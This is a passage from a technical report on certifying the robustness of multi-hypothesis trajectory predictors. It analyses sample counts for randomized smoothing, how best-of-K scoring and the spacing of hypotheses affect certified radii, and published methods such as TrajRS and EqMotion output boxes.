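The chance that at least one limit falls short is at most the sum of the individual chances, however the coordinates depend on each other. For K = 1, the sum is 48 × 0.000014 ≈ 0.07%, so the widest box that 100 copies can supply has a joint confidence of about 99.93%. For K = 20 the joint confidence is 98.6%. To restore 99.9%, one needs

n ≥ ln(48K/0.001)/0.1117,

where 0.1117 is −ln 0.894 before rounding. This is 97 copies for K = 1, 124 for K = 20 and 138 for K = 100. Each doubling of K adds about six copies, so the number grows with log K. At σ = 0.2 m, where the percentiles are closer to the median, 38 copies are enough for K = 20. (Own calculations.)

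These are the smallest sample counts that give a valid box, but that box runs from the smallest to the largest output, so it is wide. The next table shows how much wider the box has to be than one based on the exact percentiles, for Gaussian outputs with σ = 0.08 m at a joint confidence of 99.9% (own calculations).

| Noisy copies | K = 1 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100% wider | no valid box |
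| 1,000 | 20% wider | 23% wider |
| 10,000 | 6% wider | 7% wider |

Most of the copies are needed to estimate percentiles, even for a single hypothesis. Once there are enough for a reasonably tight box, additional hypotheses require few more.

A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability among several limits. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* applies it to the class probabilities of an image classifier. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies and a confidence of 99.999% per limit, which would still give a joint confidence of 99.0% for 960 limits (own calculation).

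Bahari and colleagues use 100 copies and state no confidence level. Their published algorithm does not take one as input, and it does not correct for sampling error or for the number of hypotheses. Like the 2024 version, it puts the sample percentiles into the formula as if they were exact. A limit set this way is too tight about half the time, so the chance that all 48 limits are wide enough is at most about one half.

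How much this matters can be expressed as a radius. If the limits are the 11th and the 90th smallest of 100 outputs, the true percentiles behind them will typically be off by about three points. A limit that is three points too tight covers perturbations of 0.088 m instead of 0.1 m. That is a modest loss, but it is only the typical one for a single limit. With a joint confidence of 99.9%, the same box certifies only about 0.05 m for K = 1 and 0.04 m for K = 20. (Own calculations.)

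The correction has to cover all K hypotheses, even though the paper reports results for only one, because Bahari and colleagues select the hypothesis with the smallest Certified-FDE. This choice favours boxes whose limits came out too tight by chance (own argument). The attacks on the smoothed predictor would probably not reveal that the limits are too tight, because a typical attack doesn't move the prediction to the edge of the box.

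*TrajRS* doesn't need more samples as K grows, because its yes-or-no answer leaves only one probability to bound. The same is true of center smoothing, because it measures one distance per run regardless of the number of hypotheses.

### Running times

The time a certificate takes depends mainly on whether the noisy copies of the input fit on the graphics card together. For EqMotion, Bahari and colleagues report 0.07 seconds per prediction without smoothing and 0.1 seconds with 100 noisy copies, on an NVIDIA RTX 3090. A hundred times as many inputs therefore take about 40% more time, and 124 copies would take little longer. If each further hundred copies also took 0.03 seconds, 1,000 would need about 0.4 seconds, which is the interval between two observed positions, and 10,000 would need about 3 seconds (own extrapolation). Numbered hypotheses add little time, because one pass through the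 network produces all of them.

Zhang and colleagues give no running times for *TrajRS* and describe its efficiency only as competitive with methods such as *TrajPAC*. At the speeds from the *TrajPAC* experiments, certifying best-prediction robustness with 10,000 copies and 20 draws each would take roughly three minutes per scene for Trajectron++ and about 19 hours for MID. Certifying MID on 500 scenes at four noise levels would then take more than four years, so the *TrajRS* experiments must have run it much faster or on many machines (own calculations).

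Cohen and colleagues certified image classifiers using 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds for a small image and 110 seconds for a large one. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds for a large image, because 100 copies were usually enough to identify the winning class. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. Using few copies to predict and many to certify also suits *TrajRS*, whose certificates can only be computed on recordings.

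Voráček argues that a fixed number of copies is often wasteful. If the question is only whether a scene is robust at one particular radius, ten copies may already show that it cannot be certified. However, one cannot look at the results and draw more copies if they are disappointing, because each look adds another chance of error. Voráček therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once. One version updates the limit only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and allots α/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted failure probability to the update after 2ᵏ copies, so that the shares add up to α. If all runs are safe, this method certifies a radius of σ after 64 copies (own calculation), whereas *TrajRS* draws a fixed 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the property.

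Schumann and colleagues say smoothing takes little computation, but they averaged only 20 noisy copies. Even if all 20 runs were safe, the certified radius could be at most 0.55σ at α = 0.001, or 0.14 m for σ = 0.25 m (own calculation).

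## What best-of-K scoring does to the bounds

The number of hypotheses, K, has little effect on how many samples a certificate needs, but each extra hypothesis makes best-prediction robustness easier to satisfy and all-predictions robustness harder. A best-prediction radius is therefore hard to interpret unless K is reported with it.

### Opposite effects on the two radii

When a predictor with K hypotheses gains another and the rest stay unchanged, any noisy run that already had a hypothesis within s of the true future still has one, and other runs may gain one. The probability p that a run counts as safe in the best-prediction sense can therefore only rise or stay the same. For all-predictions robustness, p can only fall or stay the same, because unsafe runs stay unsafe and a safe run becomes unsafe if the new hypothesis is more than s from the true future. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p)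 grows with p, so adding hypotheses this way can never lower the best-prediction radius or raise the all-predictions radius (own derivation).

Adding a hypothesis cannot shrink the best-prediction radius, even without smoothing. For an unmodified predictor, this radius is the distance from x to the nearest input at which all hypotheses miss, and a new hypothesis can only remove inputs from that set.

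This assumes that the old hypotheses stay in the set as K grows. As *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) points out, many current networks directly output a fixed set of K trajectories. Increasing K then means training a new network, whose outputs need not include the old ones. Suppose that at some crossing 40% of pedestrians end 3 m to the left, 20% go straight on and 40% end 3 m to the right. With one output, predicting straight on minimizes the average error. With two, predicting left and right minimizes the average best-of-2 error. The average error falls from 2.4 m to 0.6 m, but a pedestrian who goes straight on was predicted perfectly before and is now 3 m from both hypotheses. For that pedestrian and s = 1 m, the larger K removes the certificate (own example).

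A sampler such as Trajectron++ can be scored at a different K without retraining, because the first five of twenty draws are also a set of five. Drawing more samples can therefore raise its best-prediction radius without improving the model. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the same problem with ordinary best-of-K scores, which can become deceptively low as K grows.

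### Twenty independent draws

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a sampler whose draws are independent once the input is fixed. Suppose each draw is safe with probability q, and q is the same for every noisy input. The probability that a run is safe is then

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ for best-prediction robustness, and qᴷ for all-predictions robustness.

The table gives the resulting radii, before any allowance for sampling error (own calculations).

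| K | Best-prediction, q = 0.1 | Best-prediction, q = 0.3 | All-predictions, q = 0.9 | All-predictions, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |
| 2 | none | 0.03σ | 0.88σ | 2.06σ |
| 5 | none | 0.96σ | 0.23σ | 1.65σ |
| 10 | 0.39σ | 1.91σ | none | 1.31σ |
| 20 | 1.17σ | 3.16σ | none | 0.91σ |

A sampler whose draws miss 70% of the time gets no certificate with one draw. With twenty draws and σ = 0.3 m, it gets a radius of 0.95 m, or about 0.86 m if one estimates p from 10,000 noisy copies. At the edge of that radius, only half of the runs must contain a safe draw, which is possible with twenty independent draws even if each one misses almost 97% of the time (own calculations).

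Requiring every prediction to be safe moves the bound in the other direction. If each draw is safe 99% of the time, the all-predictions certificate disappears at K = 69. *TrajRS* (Zhang et al.) avoids this decline because its 99% target applies to the sampler's whole output distribution, regardless of how many hypotheses the planner later draws.

### Noisy inputs that extra draws cannot rescue

In practice, q varies from one noisy input to the next. Noise can make a walking pedestrian appear to stand still or turn back, and few draws, if any, may then land near the true path. If q is zero for a share h of the noisy inputs, p cannot exceed 1 − h for any K, and the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − h). When h is one half or more, this limit is zero or negative, so increasing K cannot produce a certificate.

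A single draw is safe 30% of the time in every row of the next table, yet the radii differ enormously (own calculations).

| Probability q that a draw is safe | K = 5 | K = 20 | Limit for large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every noisy input | 0.96σ | 3.16σ | none |
| 0 for 10% of inputs, 33% for the rest | 0.78σ | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| 0 for 40% of inputs, 50% for the rest | 0.21σ | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
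| 0 for 70% of inputs, 100% for the rest | no certificate | no certificate | no certificate |

The first row is the best case because 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ is a concave function of q, so any variation in q around its average lowers p. For all-predictions robustness, the function qᴷ is convex, so variation raises the probability. For example, if every draw is safe on 99% of the noisy inputs and none is safe on the other 1%, the radius stays at 2.33σ for every K instead of falling to 0.91σ. K therefore has its largest possible effect in both directions when q is constant (own derivation).

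If q is small but positive, enough draws will in theory include a safe one, but at q = 1% a set of 20 draws does so only 18% of the time. Recording the share of safe draws for each noisy copy would show how close a real sampler comes to its limit. The all-predictions experiments in *TrajRS* must already have produced these shares, because they used 1,000 draws per copy, but the paper doesn't report them. Its best-prediction experiments all use K = 20, so nobody has measured how the radius of a real predictor grows with K.

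### A lower starting error, the same sensitivity

A certificate can also come from a limit on how fast the errors change. Write e_k(x) for the error of hypothesis k at input x. The error is L-Lipschitz if

|e_k(x′) − e_k(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

for all x and x′, which means that it changes by at most L metres per metre of perturbation. Let m(x) be the smallest of the K errors. If all the errors are L-Lipschitz and hypothesis j is the best at x, then

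m(x′) ≤ e_j(x′) ≤ e_j(x) + L‖x′ − x‖ = m(x) + L‖x′ − x‖.

Exchanging x and x′ gives the opposite inequality, so the best-of-K error is L-Lipschitz too, even where the best hypothesis changes. It stays at or below s for every perturbation of up to

(s − m(x))/L.

Increasing K can improve only the starting error m(x) in this formula. With s = 2 m and L = 5, lowering m(x) from 1.2 to 0.4 m doubles the radius from 0.16 to 0.32 m. A hypothesis that matches the true trajectory exactly would raise it to only 0.4 m. Similarly, the smoothing lemma allows Φ⁻¹(p) to fall by at most 1/σ per metre of perturbation, and extra hypotheses raise the starting value of Φ⁻¹(p) without changing that limit (own derivations).

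Bahari and colleagues' results for EqMotion fit this pattern. Going from one output to 20 lowered the smoothed predictor's FDE from 1.13 to 0.39 m and its Certified-FDE, the guaranteed error, from 2.07 to 1.38 m. The gap between the two errors, which is the allowance for perturbations, hardly changed, going from 0.94 to 0.99 m (own calculation). This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison involves two separately trained networks.

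Using one L for all hypotheses hides a way in which an extra one can help. If hypothesis k has its own constant L_k, the bound becomes

m(x′) ≤ min over k of (e_k(x) + L_k‖x′ − x‖).

Suppose one hypothesis repeats the last observed step and another extrapolates the average pace, with endpoint sensitivities of 17.7 and 2.9. In one scene, their errors are 0.3 and 0.8 m. For perturbations of up to 0.1 m, their errors are guaranteed not to exceed 2.07 and 1.09 m, respectively. Adding the second hypothesis therefore nearly halves the guaranteed best-of-2 error (own calculation), but the best-of-2 score on clean data stays at 0.3 m. A developer who prunes the set by clean-data scores would remove the second hypothesis.

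### When the best hypothesis changes

Certifying each hypothesis separately and keeping the best result is valid but can be wasteful. Over the set B of allowed inputs,

max over x′ of min over k of e_k(x′) ≤ min over k of max over x′ of e_k(x′).

This follows because, for any hypothesis j and any x′ in B, the smallest error at x′ is at most e_j(x′), which is at most the worst error of j over B. The worst case of the smallest error is therefore no larger than the worst error of j. This holds for every j, including the one whose worst error is smallest.

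Suppose a pedestrian ends 6 m ahead. A fast hypothesis ends at 6.6 m and a slow one at 5.4 m, and a perturbation can shift both together, forwards or backwards, by up to 0.8 m. Either hypothesis alone can be off by 1.4 m. But any shift that moves one away from the truth moves the other towards it, so the best-of-2 error never exceeds its unperturbed value of 0.6 m (own example). The gap between individual and best-of-2 errors is most extreme in an index swap. If two hypotheses on opposite sides of the street trade places, each has a worst-case error of 6 m, while the best-of-2 error stays at zero.

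### Two rules for picking the best of twenty

The two versions of the box method correspond to different sides of this inequality. In 2024, Bahari and colleagues kept the hypothesis nearest the true future in each noisy run, so the index of the chosen hypothesis could change between runs. In 2025, they selected one of the 20 boxes afterwards, which ties the result to a single index.

| Smoothed EqMotion | FDE (m) | FBD (m) | Certified-FDE (m) |
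|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1.13 | 0.99 | 2.07 |
| 20 outputs, nearest in each run (2024) | 0.39 | 0.51 | not reported |
| 20 outputs, best box afterwards (2025) | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.38 |

The box is smaller under the 2024 rule, as expected if the best hypothesis sometimes changes. The denoiser also changed between the versions, from a Wiener filter to a diffusion model. This change probably explains little of the difference, since the FBD of the single-output predictor is 0.99 m in both versions, but it could affect the 20-output network differently. The inequality applies to errors, so it doesn't guarantee which box is smaller. For example, if one hypothesis always ends half a metre left of the truth and another matches the truth in 40% of the runs, switching between them gives a wider box than always using the first (own example).

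The 2025 rule is more useful than the 2024 rule, which works only on recordings. The 2025 rule's box belongs to a numbered output that a car can compute, and a planner could in principle use all 20 boxes. *TrajRS* states that the box method certifies "only the single best output mode". That describes the 2024 rule, but the 2025 algorithm certifies all 20 outputs and reports one.

Bahari and colleagues attribute the drop in FBD from 0.99 to 0.64 m to each output specializing in a specific behaviour. But reporting only the hypothesis with the smallest certified error could produce much the same drop. If the certified errors of 20 hypotheses varied like independent Gaussian values, the smallest would be on average 1.9 standard deviations below their mean, and that hypothesis would tend to have a small box. The average FBD over all 20 hypotheses would distinguish between the two explanations.

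The published averages also imply that the selected boxes are lopsided around the median prediction. A corner's distance from the true endpoint is at most the centre's distance plus half the diagonal, so the centre is at least 1.38 − 0.64 = 0.74 m from the truth on average. The median prediction is only 0.39 m from the truth on average, which puts it at least 0.35 m off-centre in a box with a half-diagonal of 0.64 m. Occasional index swaps would stretch boxes to one side in this way. Alternatively, the three averages may not all describe the same hypothesis. The single-output figures show no such discrepancy (own analysis).

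### Certificates for the top k labels

A similar problem in image classification is to keep the correct label among the first k, even if it isn't first. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived a radius within which no perturbation can push the label out of the top k. The base classifier assigns one label to each noisy copy of the image, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels assigned most often.

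The correct label drops out only if k rivals all overtake it, and the rivals have to share the remaining votes. Let p be a lower limit on the correct label's share of the votes. Take the k strongest rivals, and let P_t be an upper limit on the combined share of the weakest t among them. The label stays in the top k as long as, for at least one t between 1 and k,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ)/t.

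The left side is the smallest share the correct label can have after a perturbation of size R. The right side is the largest average share the t rivals can jointly reach. At least one rival must be at or below that average, so it cannot overtake the correct label. If the correct label has 30% of the votes and five rivals have 14% each, the radius is 0.28σ for the top 1 and 0.44σ for the top 5 (own calculation).

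On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Jia and colleagues certified 46.6% of the test images for the top 1, 57.8% for the top 3 and 62.8% for the top 5, at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5. As the radius grew, the gains from a larger k stayed about the same on ImageNet but shrank on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels.

Photographs often show several objects, so more than one label can be correct. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies that at least e of the correct labels stay among the k returned. The base classifier assigns k′ labels to each noisy copy of the image, and the smoothed classifier returns k labels. A larger k raised the certified share of correct labels found. A larger k′ improved the scores on clean images but made them fall faster as the perturbation grew.

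The rule that extra hypotheses never lower the best-prediction radius still holds for *TrajRS*, although the K trajectories of each run correspond to k′, because a stray trajectory does not affect whether a safe one is counted. Extra labels per copy, by contrast, also bring votes for wrong labels, which compete with the correct ones for the same k places. Trajectories would also compete in any method that has to reduce all the noisy runs to K trajectories, for instance by clustering them (own argument).

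*MultiGuard* also gets stronger bounds by treating the correct labels jointly, because an attacker may be able to push out either of two correct labels but would find it harder to push out both at once. For the same reason, the worst case of a minimum can be better than the minimum of the worst cases. Suppose k′ = 1, R = σ and each of two correct labels has 30% of the votes. Bounded separately, each is guaranteed only 6.4%. Together they start with 60% and keep at least 22.8%, so the stronger of them has at least 11.4% (own calculation). On VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, joint bounds raised the certified share of correct labels found from 48.8% to 66.4%.

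Trajectory recordings contain only one future per pedestrian, so there is no set of futures to bound jointly. Some driving data marks several valid futures for the same scene. *WZPlanner* (2026), on path planning through road works, uses scenes in which annotators marked every valid route. For such data, one could certify the event that at least e of the marked routes have a hypothesis within s, and the smoothing lemma would apply unchanged (own argument).

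### Whether a planner can use the best of K

The main objection to best-of-K certificates is that the best hypothesis can be identified only from the recording. *PLOP* (2020) warned that one trajectory with an extremely low probability can bring the score close to zero even when all the others are poor.

A larger K also does not make the best hypothesis easier to find. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a planner that scores its candidate trajectories with some error and picks the one with the highest score. Each additional candidate adds another chance that a worse one will score highest. If every other candidate is worse than the best by one standard deviation of the scoring error, and the errors are Gaussian, the planner finds the best of 2 candidates 76% of the time, the best of 5 49% of the time and the best of 20 23% of the time (own calculation).

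The measured loss can be large. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) adds five candidates from simple motion models to a neural forecast. Always choosing the best of the six would lower the ADE from 0.90 to 0.50 m, or about 45%. The trained network that combines the candidates reduced the ADE by at most 2% on the three predictors tested.

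The argument for best-of-K scoring is that the future is ambiguous and a recording contains only one version of it. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026) notes that a valid alternative manoeuvre still counts as an error when the logged path is the only reference. In *WZPlanner*, the top-ranked path had an ADE of 0.081 m in the 2,745 frames with a single valid route, and the better of the two hypotheses had 0.075 m. In the 35 frames with several valid routes, the figures were 0.246 m and 0.124 m. The gap per frame is about twenty times as large in the ambiguous frames, where even a perfect planner might be unable to tell which route the recording would follow.

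Ambiguity justifies scoring the set leniently, but the score shouldn't be treated as the error of a planner that acts on one forecast. Optimizing for the score can make planning from one forecast harder because it distorts the model's probabilities. According to *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024), a model fitted this way estimates the square root of the true probability density, so a place that is four times as likely as another appears only twice as likely.

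Best-prediction robustness is the right property for one kind of planner, which keeps the car more than s away from every hypothesis. This planner doesn't need to identify the best hypothesis. As long as one of them is within s of the pedestrian's true path, the car keeps clear of the pedestrian. That distance must stay within s at every time step, which neither ADE nor FDE ensures, and the guarantee must cover the hypotheses that the car receives, which the *TrajRS* certificate does not (own argument). The planner also can't ignore unlikely hypotheses to gain room. For this reason, Figueiredo and colleagues reject pruning small clusters in safety-critical settings, although some defences for language models do it.

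A best-prediction radius does not account for how much space the predictions cover. In their best-prediction experiments on ETH/UCY, Zhang and colleagues set s to 2 m, about seven to ten times the average error of the base models. At that threshold, a 4 × 5 grid of fixed endpoints covers an area of 11 by 14 m. A predictor that ignored its input and always returned those 20 endpoints would have an unlimited best-prediction radius in FDE for everyone who ends up in that area (own calculation). A car that kept 2 m away from every endpoint could not enter the area.

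## Whether diversity tightens or loosens the guarantee

A predictor can cover more of the possible futures by adding hypotheses, or by keeping K the same and placing its hypotheses further apart. Spacing them out makes best-prediction robustness easier to certify, until the hypotheses leave gaps between them or spread beyond where people plausibly go. It can only make all-predictions robustness harder to certify. Output boxes stay the same size unless hypotheses swap indices, in which case the boxes grow with the distance between the hypotheses.

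### Five hypotheses, closer together or further apart

Suppose a predictor outputs five final positions for a pedestrian, spaced d apart across a street and centred on 0. The true final position is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4 m, and a hypothesis is safe if it lies within s = 1 m of it. Each hypothesis covers a 2 m stretch. With d = 0.5 m, the five stretches overlap and together cover −2 to 2 m, so at least one hypothesis is safe in half of the cases.

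To turn this coverage into a certificate, suppose that an allowed perturbation can move each hypothesis by up to 0.5 m. The effect depends on whether all five hypotheses must move together or can move separately. The table shows the share of pedestrians for whom each property holds however the hypotheses move within that limit. All figures in this example were calculated for this report.

| Spacing d (m) | One safe, no drift | One safe, drifting together | One safe, drifting separately | All five safe, no drift | All five safe, with drift |
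|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

A predictor can be too diverse even for the most lenient property. At d = 3 m, the outer two hypotheses end at −6 and 6 m, where nobody goes, and the other three leave gaps between them.

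The two kinds of drift give different results only for spacings above 1 m and up to 2 m. At wider spacings, the covered stretches no longer touch, so drifting together protects no more pedestrians than drifting separately. Between 1 and 2 m, if all the hypotheses drift to the right, a pedestrian who is no longer covered by one is covered by its left-hand neighbour, whereas a gap opens if two neighbours drift apart. When neighbours can drift apart, the best spacing is 1 to 1.75 m, and no spacing protects more than 62.5% of pedestrians. To choose a useful spread, a developer therefore needs to know to what extent the hypotheses move together under perturbation, which no published certificate reports.

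Smoothing produces the same pattern in the certified radius. Suppose input noise with σ = 0.1 m shifts all five hypotheses together by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the pedestrian ends at 2.5 m. Smoothing then gives no best-prediction certificate at d = 0.5 m. Before any allowance for sampling, the certified radius is 0.10 m at d = 1 m, rises to 0.34 m at d = 1.6 m and falls back to 0.10 m at d = 3 m.

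### The other guarantees

For all-predictions robustness, diversity sets a lower limit on the threshold s. If every hypothesis lies within s of the truth, any two lie within 2s of each other, so s must be at least half the distance between the two that are furthest apart, however accurate the predictor is. At d = 1.6 m that distance is 6.4 m, so s must be at least 3.2 m, or 3.7 m with the drift. That is enough only for a pedestrian who ends exactly in the middle. To include everyone from −4 to 4 m, s would have to be 7.7 m (own calculations).

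Pure robustness, which asks whether each perturbed hypothesis has an unperturbed one nearby, can become too easy to satisfy if the hypotheses form a dense fan. If five hypotheses are spaced d = 1 m apart, every point between the outermost two is within 0.5 m of some hypothesis. At the 0.5 m threshold that *TrajPAC* uses, pure robustness would hold even if a perturbation moved all five to one end of the fan. Two-sided robustness would need a threshold of 4d, or 4 m, to tolerate the same change. Wider spacing therefore increases the threshold that two-sided robustness needs to tolerate the loss of a hypothesis (own derivation).

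In this example, the output box of each numbered hypothesis is 1 m wide whatever the spacing d, because its width depends on how far that hypothesis moves, not on where the others are. If neighbours can swap indices, their boxes widen to 1 + d, which is 2.6 m at d = 1.6 m. If the first and last can swap, their boxes widen to 1 + 4d, or 7.4 m at the same spacing. For a sampler that picks one of the five positions at random, a median box would also include the spread between hypotheses. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.08 m, it would run from the first position to the last, which is 6.4 m at d = 1.6 m even without any drift (own calculations).

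Diversity is the distance between hypotheses for one input, while a box measures how one output varies between noisy copies of that input. Schumann and colleagues suggest investigating whether a planner could use the variance of the noisy outputs to judge how uncertain the base predictor is. For a sampler, that variance would combine diversity with sensitivity to noise, so a high value could mean either that the prediction is fragile or that the pedestrian has several options (own argument).

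Conformal regions around the nearest hypothesis respond differently again, first shrinking and then growing as the hypotheses spread out. To contain the true position 90% of the time, the five balls in the example need a radius of 3.6 m at d = 0 but only 0.72 m at d = 1.6 m. They cover a total of 7.2 m in both cases because the pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere. At d = 3 m, the radius rises to 1.3 m and the total to 13 m, much of it where the pedestrian never goes. Spreading the hypotheses too far therefore leaves a planner less space without adding coverage (own calculations).

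### How training spreads the hypotheses

If one trains every hypothesis to match every recorded future, they all end up in the same place. In the spacing example, with squared distance as the loss, each of the five would settle at 0 m, the average future. Winner-takes-all training avoids this by correcting only the hypothesis closest to the recorded future:

k* = the k with the smallest ‖ŷ_k − y‖,  loss = −log p_k* − log N(y; ŷ_k*, Σ_k*).

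Here p_k is the probability the network assigns to hypothesis k, and N is a Gaussian density centred on the predicted trajectory. Variety loss applies the same idea to samplers by drawing K trajectories during training and updating the network based only on the best one.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that this is closely related to K-means clustering. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero puts each hypothesis at the mean of the futures it wins:

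ŷ_k = (1/N_k) · Σ y_i, summed over the N_k futures closest to hypothesis k.

For five hypotheses and futures spread evenly from −4 to 4 m, the best solution divides the range into five equal parts and places a hypothesis in the middle of each. The resulting spacing of 1.6 m covers every pedestrian in the example, but this is partly luck, since training does not account for s. With three hypotheses, the spacing would be 2.67 m, and a quarter of the pedestrians would end in the gaps. Training on clean inputs also does not account for drift. If all five hypotheses drift together, a spacing of 1.75 m would protect everyone, while 1.6 m leaves 7.5% unprotected (own calculations).

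K-means also tends to split one large group into several when it has more centres than there are groups. Wu and colleagues found this in vehicle predictors with 64 outputs, where many hypotheses described the same manoeuvre. They say that hard assignment is also unstable under small perturbations, but they did not perturb the input in their experiments. If this instability leads to index swaps, those between near-duplicates would do little harm. Twenty hypotheses spread evenly over 8 m are 0.4 m apart, so swapping neighbours would widen a box by only that much, while swapping different manoeuvres would widen it by several metres (own argument).

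Winner-takes-all training does not penalize a losing hypothesis for being unrealistic. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) reports that, in a scene where one vehicle had to yield to another, one hypothesis from a transformer trained this way had both vehicles suddenly driving backwards, and another had them stopping abruptly. Such hypotheses do not harm a best-prediction certificate but can rule out an all-predictions one. The same study tested a conditional variational autoencoder, which draws a hidden variable at random and decodes it into a trajectory. A stronger penalty on the information in that variable kept all the hypotheses plausible but made them minor variations of one another. This would suit all-predictions robustness if the shared forecast was right.

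Some methods add a loss term that acts directly on the distances. *Agent-Centric Social Trajectory Prediction* (2026) combines winner-takes-all training with a penalty that enforces a minimum distance between the predicted endpoints. Setting this margin is almost the same as setting d. A margin above 2s would force gaps between the hypotheses in which all of them are unsafe. If the hypotheses can drift separately by t, gaps appear when the margin exceeds 2(s − t), which is only 1 m in the example (own argument).

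Diversity samplers instead leave a trained predictor unchanged and choose which K values of its hidden variable to decode, penalizing pairs of similar trajectories. AgentFormer has such a sampler. The gain over random draws can be large. In the example, five independent draws from the pedestrian's true distribution would cover 73% of cases, while five evenly spaced hypotheses would cover 100% (own calculation). Random draws follow the probabilities faithfully, but some land close together and leave other places uncovered.

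### Spreading the same number of hypotheses

Wu and colleagues provide a useful test of spread at a fixed K, although they did not design it for robustness. Their predictors produce 64 trajectories, which a selection rule reduces to five. One rule keeps the five most probable. Another, non-maximum suppression, also selects by probability but skips any trajectory that ends within 1.2 m of one already chosen. A third merges the 64 into five weighted averages. The network and its 64 outputs stay the same, so any difference comes from the selection. The results below are for nuScenes, where a miss means that all five hypotheses end too far from the truth.

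| Predictor | Best-of-5 FDE: most probable (m) | Spaced apart (m) | Merged (m) | Misses: most probable | Spaced apart | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-e2e | 5.37 | 4.44 | 2.85 | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| EMP | 4.86 | 4.40 | 2.53 | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| Wayformer | 8.29 | 7.02 | 3.05 | 71% | 64% | 63% |

Spacing the hypotheses apart reduced misses by 7 to 10 percentage points, but by only 1 to 4 points on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The miss rate matters more than the average error because best-prediction robustness also depends on whether every hypothesis is too far away. The two measures can rank methods differently. On the Waymo data, merging gave a much lower FDE than spacing but more misses for all three predictors. Wayformer's miss rate was 76% with merging and 68% with spacing.

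These results support the left-hand side of the spacing table, where more spread means better coverage, but they give no evidence about drift. The rules could also behave differently under perturbation, since a small change in the probabilities might replace one of the five selected trajectories with a quite different one (own argument).

*TrajRS* contains a similar comparison. Its smoothed predictor pools the trajectories from all noisy copies and uses K-medoids to choose 20 representatives that keep the total distance from each trajectory to its nearest representative small. K-medoids therefore does much the same thing at prediction time as winner-takes-all does in training. At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.1 m, this method reduced AgentFormer's best-of-20 ADE from 0.28 to 0.14 m and MID's from 0.27 to 0.21 m. Trajectron++ barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.28 m, and MemoNet rose from 0.21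 to 0.23 m.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to clustering, which they say reduces the influence of predictions far from the truth. A better spread of the 20 representatives could explain the gains equally well (own argument). Clustering the same number of trajectories from the unperturbed input would separate the effect of clustering from that of noise. Comparing the distances between the 20 trajectories before and after would show whether the set became more diverse.

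### One output or twenty in EqMotion

The only published comparison of output boxes for one and several hypotheses uses EqMotion. Its FBD was 0.99 m with one output and 0.64 m with 20. Bahari and colleagues attribute the smaller box to specialization.

Distance between hypotheses alone would not shrink a box, as the spacing example shows. But specialization can make each output less sensitive. Suppose that a pedestrian at the street corner ends at either −3 or 3 m. A network with a single output, trained on squared error, predicts the average

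−3π + 3(1 − π),

where π is the estimated probability of going left. If a perturbation raises π from 0.3 to 0.7, the prediction moves from 1.2 to −1.2 m. A network trained on plain distance would jump from one street to the other as π passed one half. Two specialized outputs could stay at −3 and 3 m throughout, so their boxes would be much smaller (own example).

In this case, the sensitivity has moved from the positions to the probabilities, which output boxes do not limit. This is an improvement for a planner that avoids every hypothesis, but not for one that follows the most probable hypothesis.

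The EqMotion figures cannot show how much of the gain comes from this mechanism, partly because the reported box is the one with the lowest Certified-FDE. Bahari and colleagues also do not state the noise level σ for either network or measure how far apart the 20 hypotheses are.

A fairer test (our suggestion) would keep K = 20, compare winner-takes-all training with a loss that corrects all 20 outputs, and report the average box size over all hypotheses at the same σ. If specialization is the cause, the average box size should shrink too, except where the hypotheses swap indices.

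### Four predictors when every prediction counts

Zhang and colleagues cite AgentFormer as an example of a diverse predictor that needs a larger safety threshold for all-predictions robustness. Their *TrajRS* results for one pedestrian in the Hotel scene seem consistent with this. The table lists each certified radius with the approximate share of noisy copies that must have passed to produce it (shares calculated for this report).

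| Smoothed predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ and MID | 0.73 m (100%) | 0.73 m (100%) | 0.73 m (100%) | 0.73 m (100%) |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m (84%) | 0.48 m (97%) | 0.70 m (99.9%) |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m (76%) | 0.38 m (93%) | 0.56 m (99%) |

A copy passes only if nearly all of its 1,000 draws are within s of the true path. The 0.73 m entries are at the sampling limit. "None" means that the algorithm issued no certificate, either because too few copies passed or because the medoid trajectory itself was more than s from the true path.

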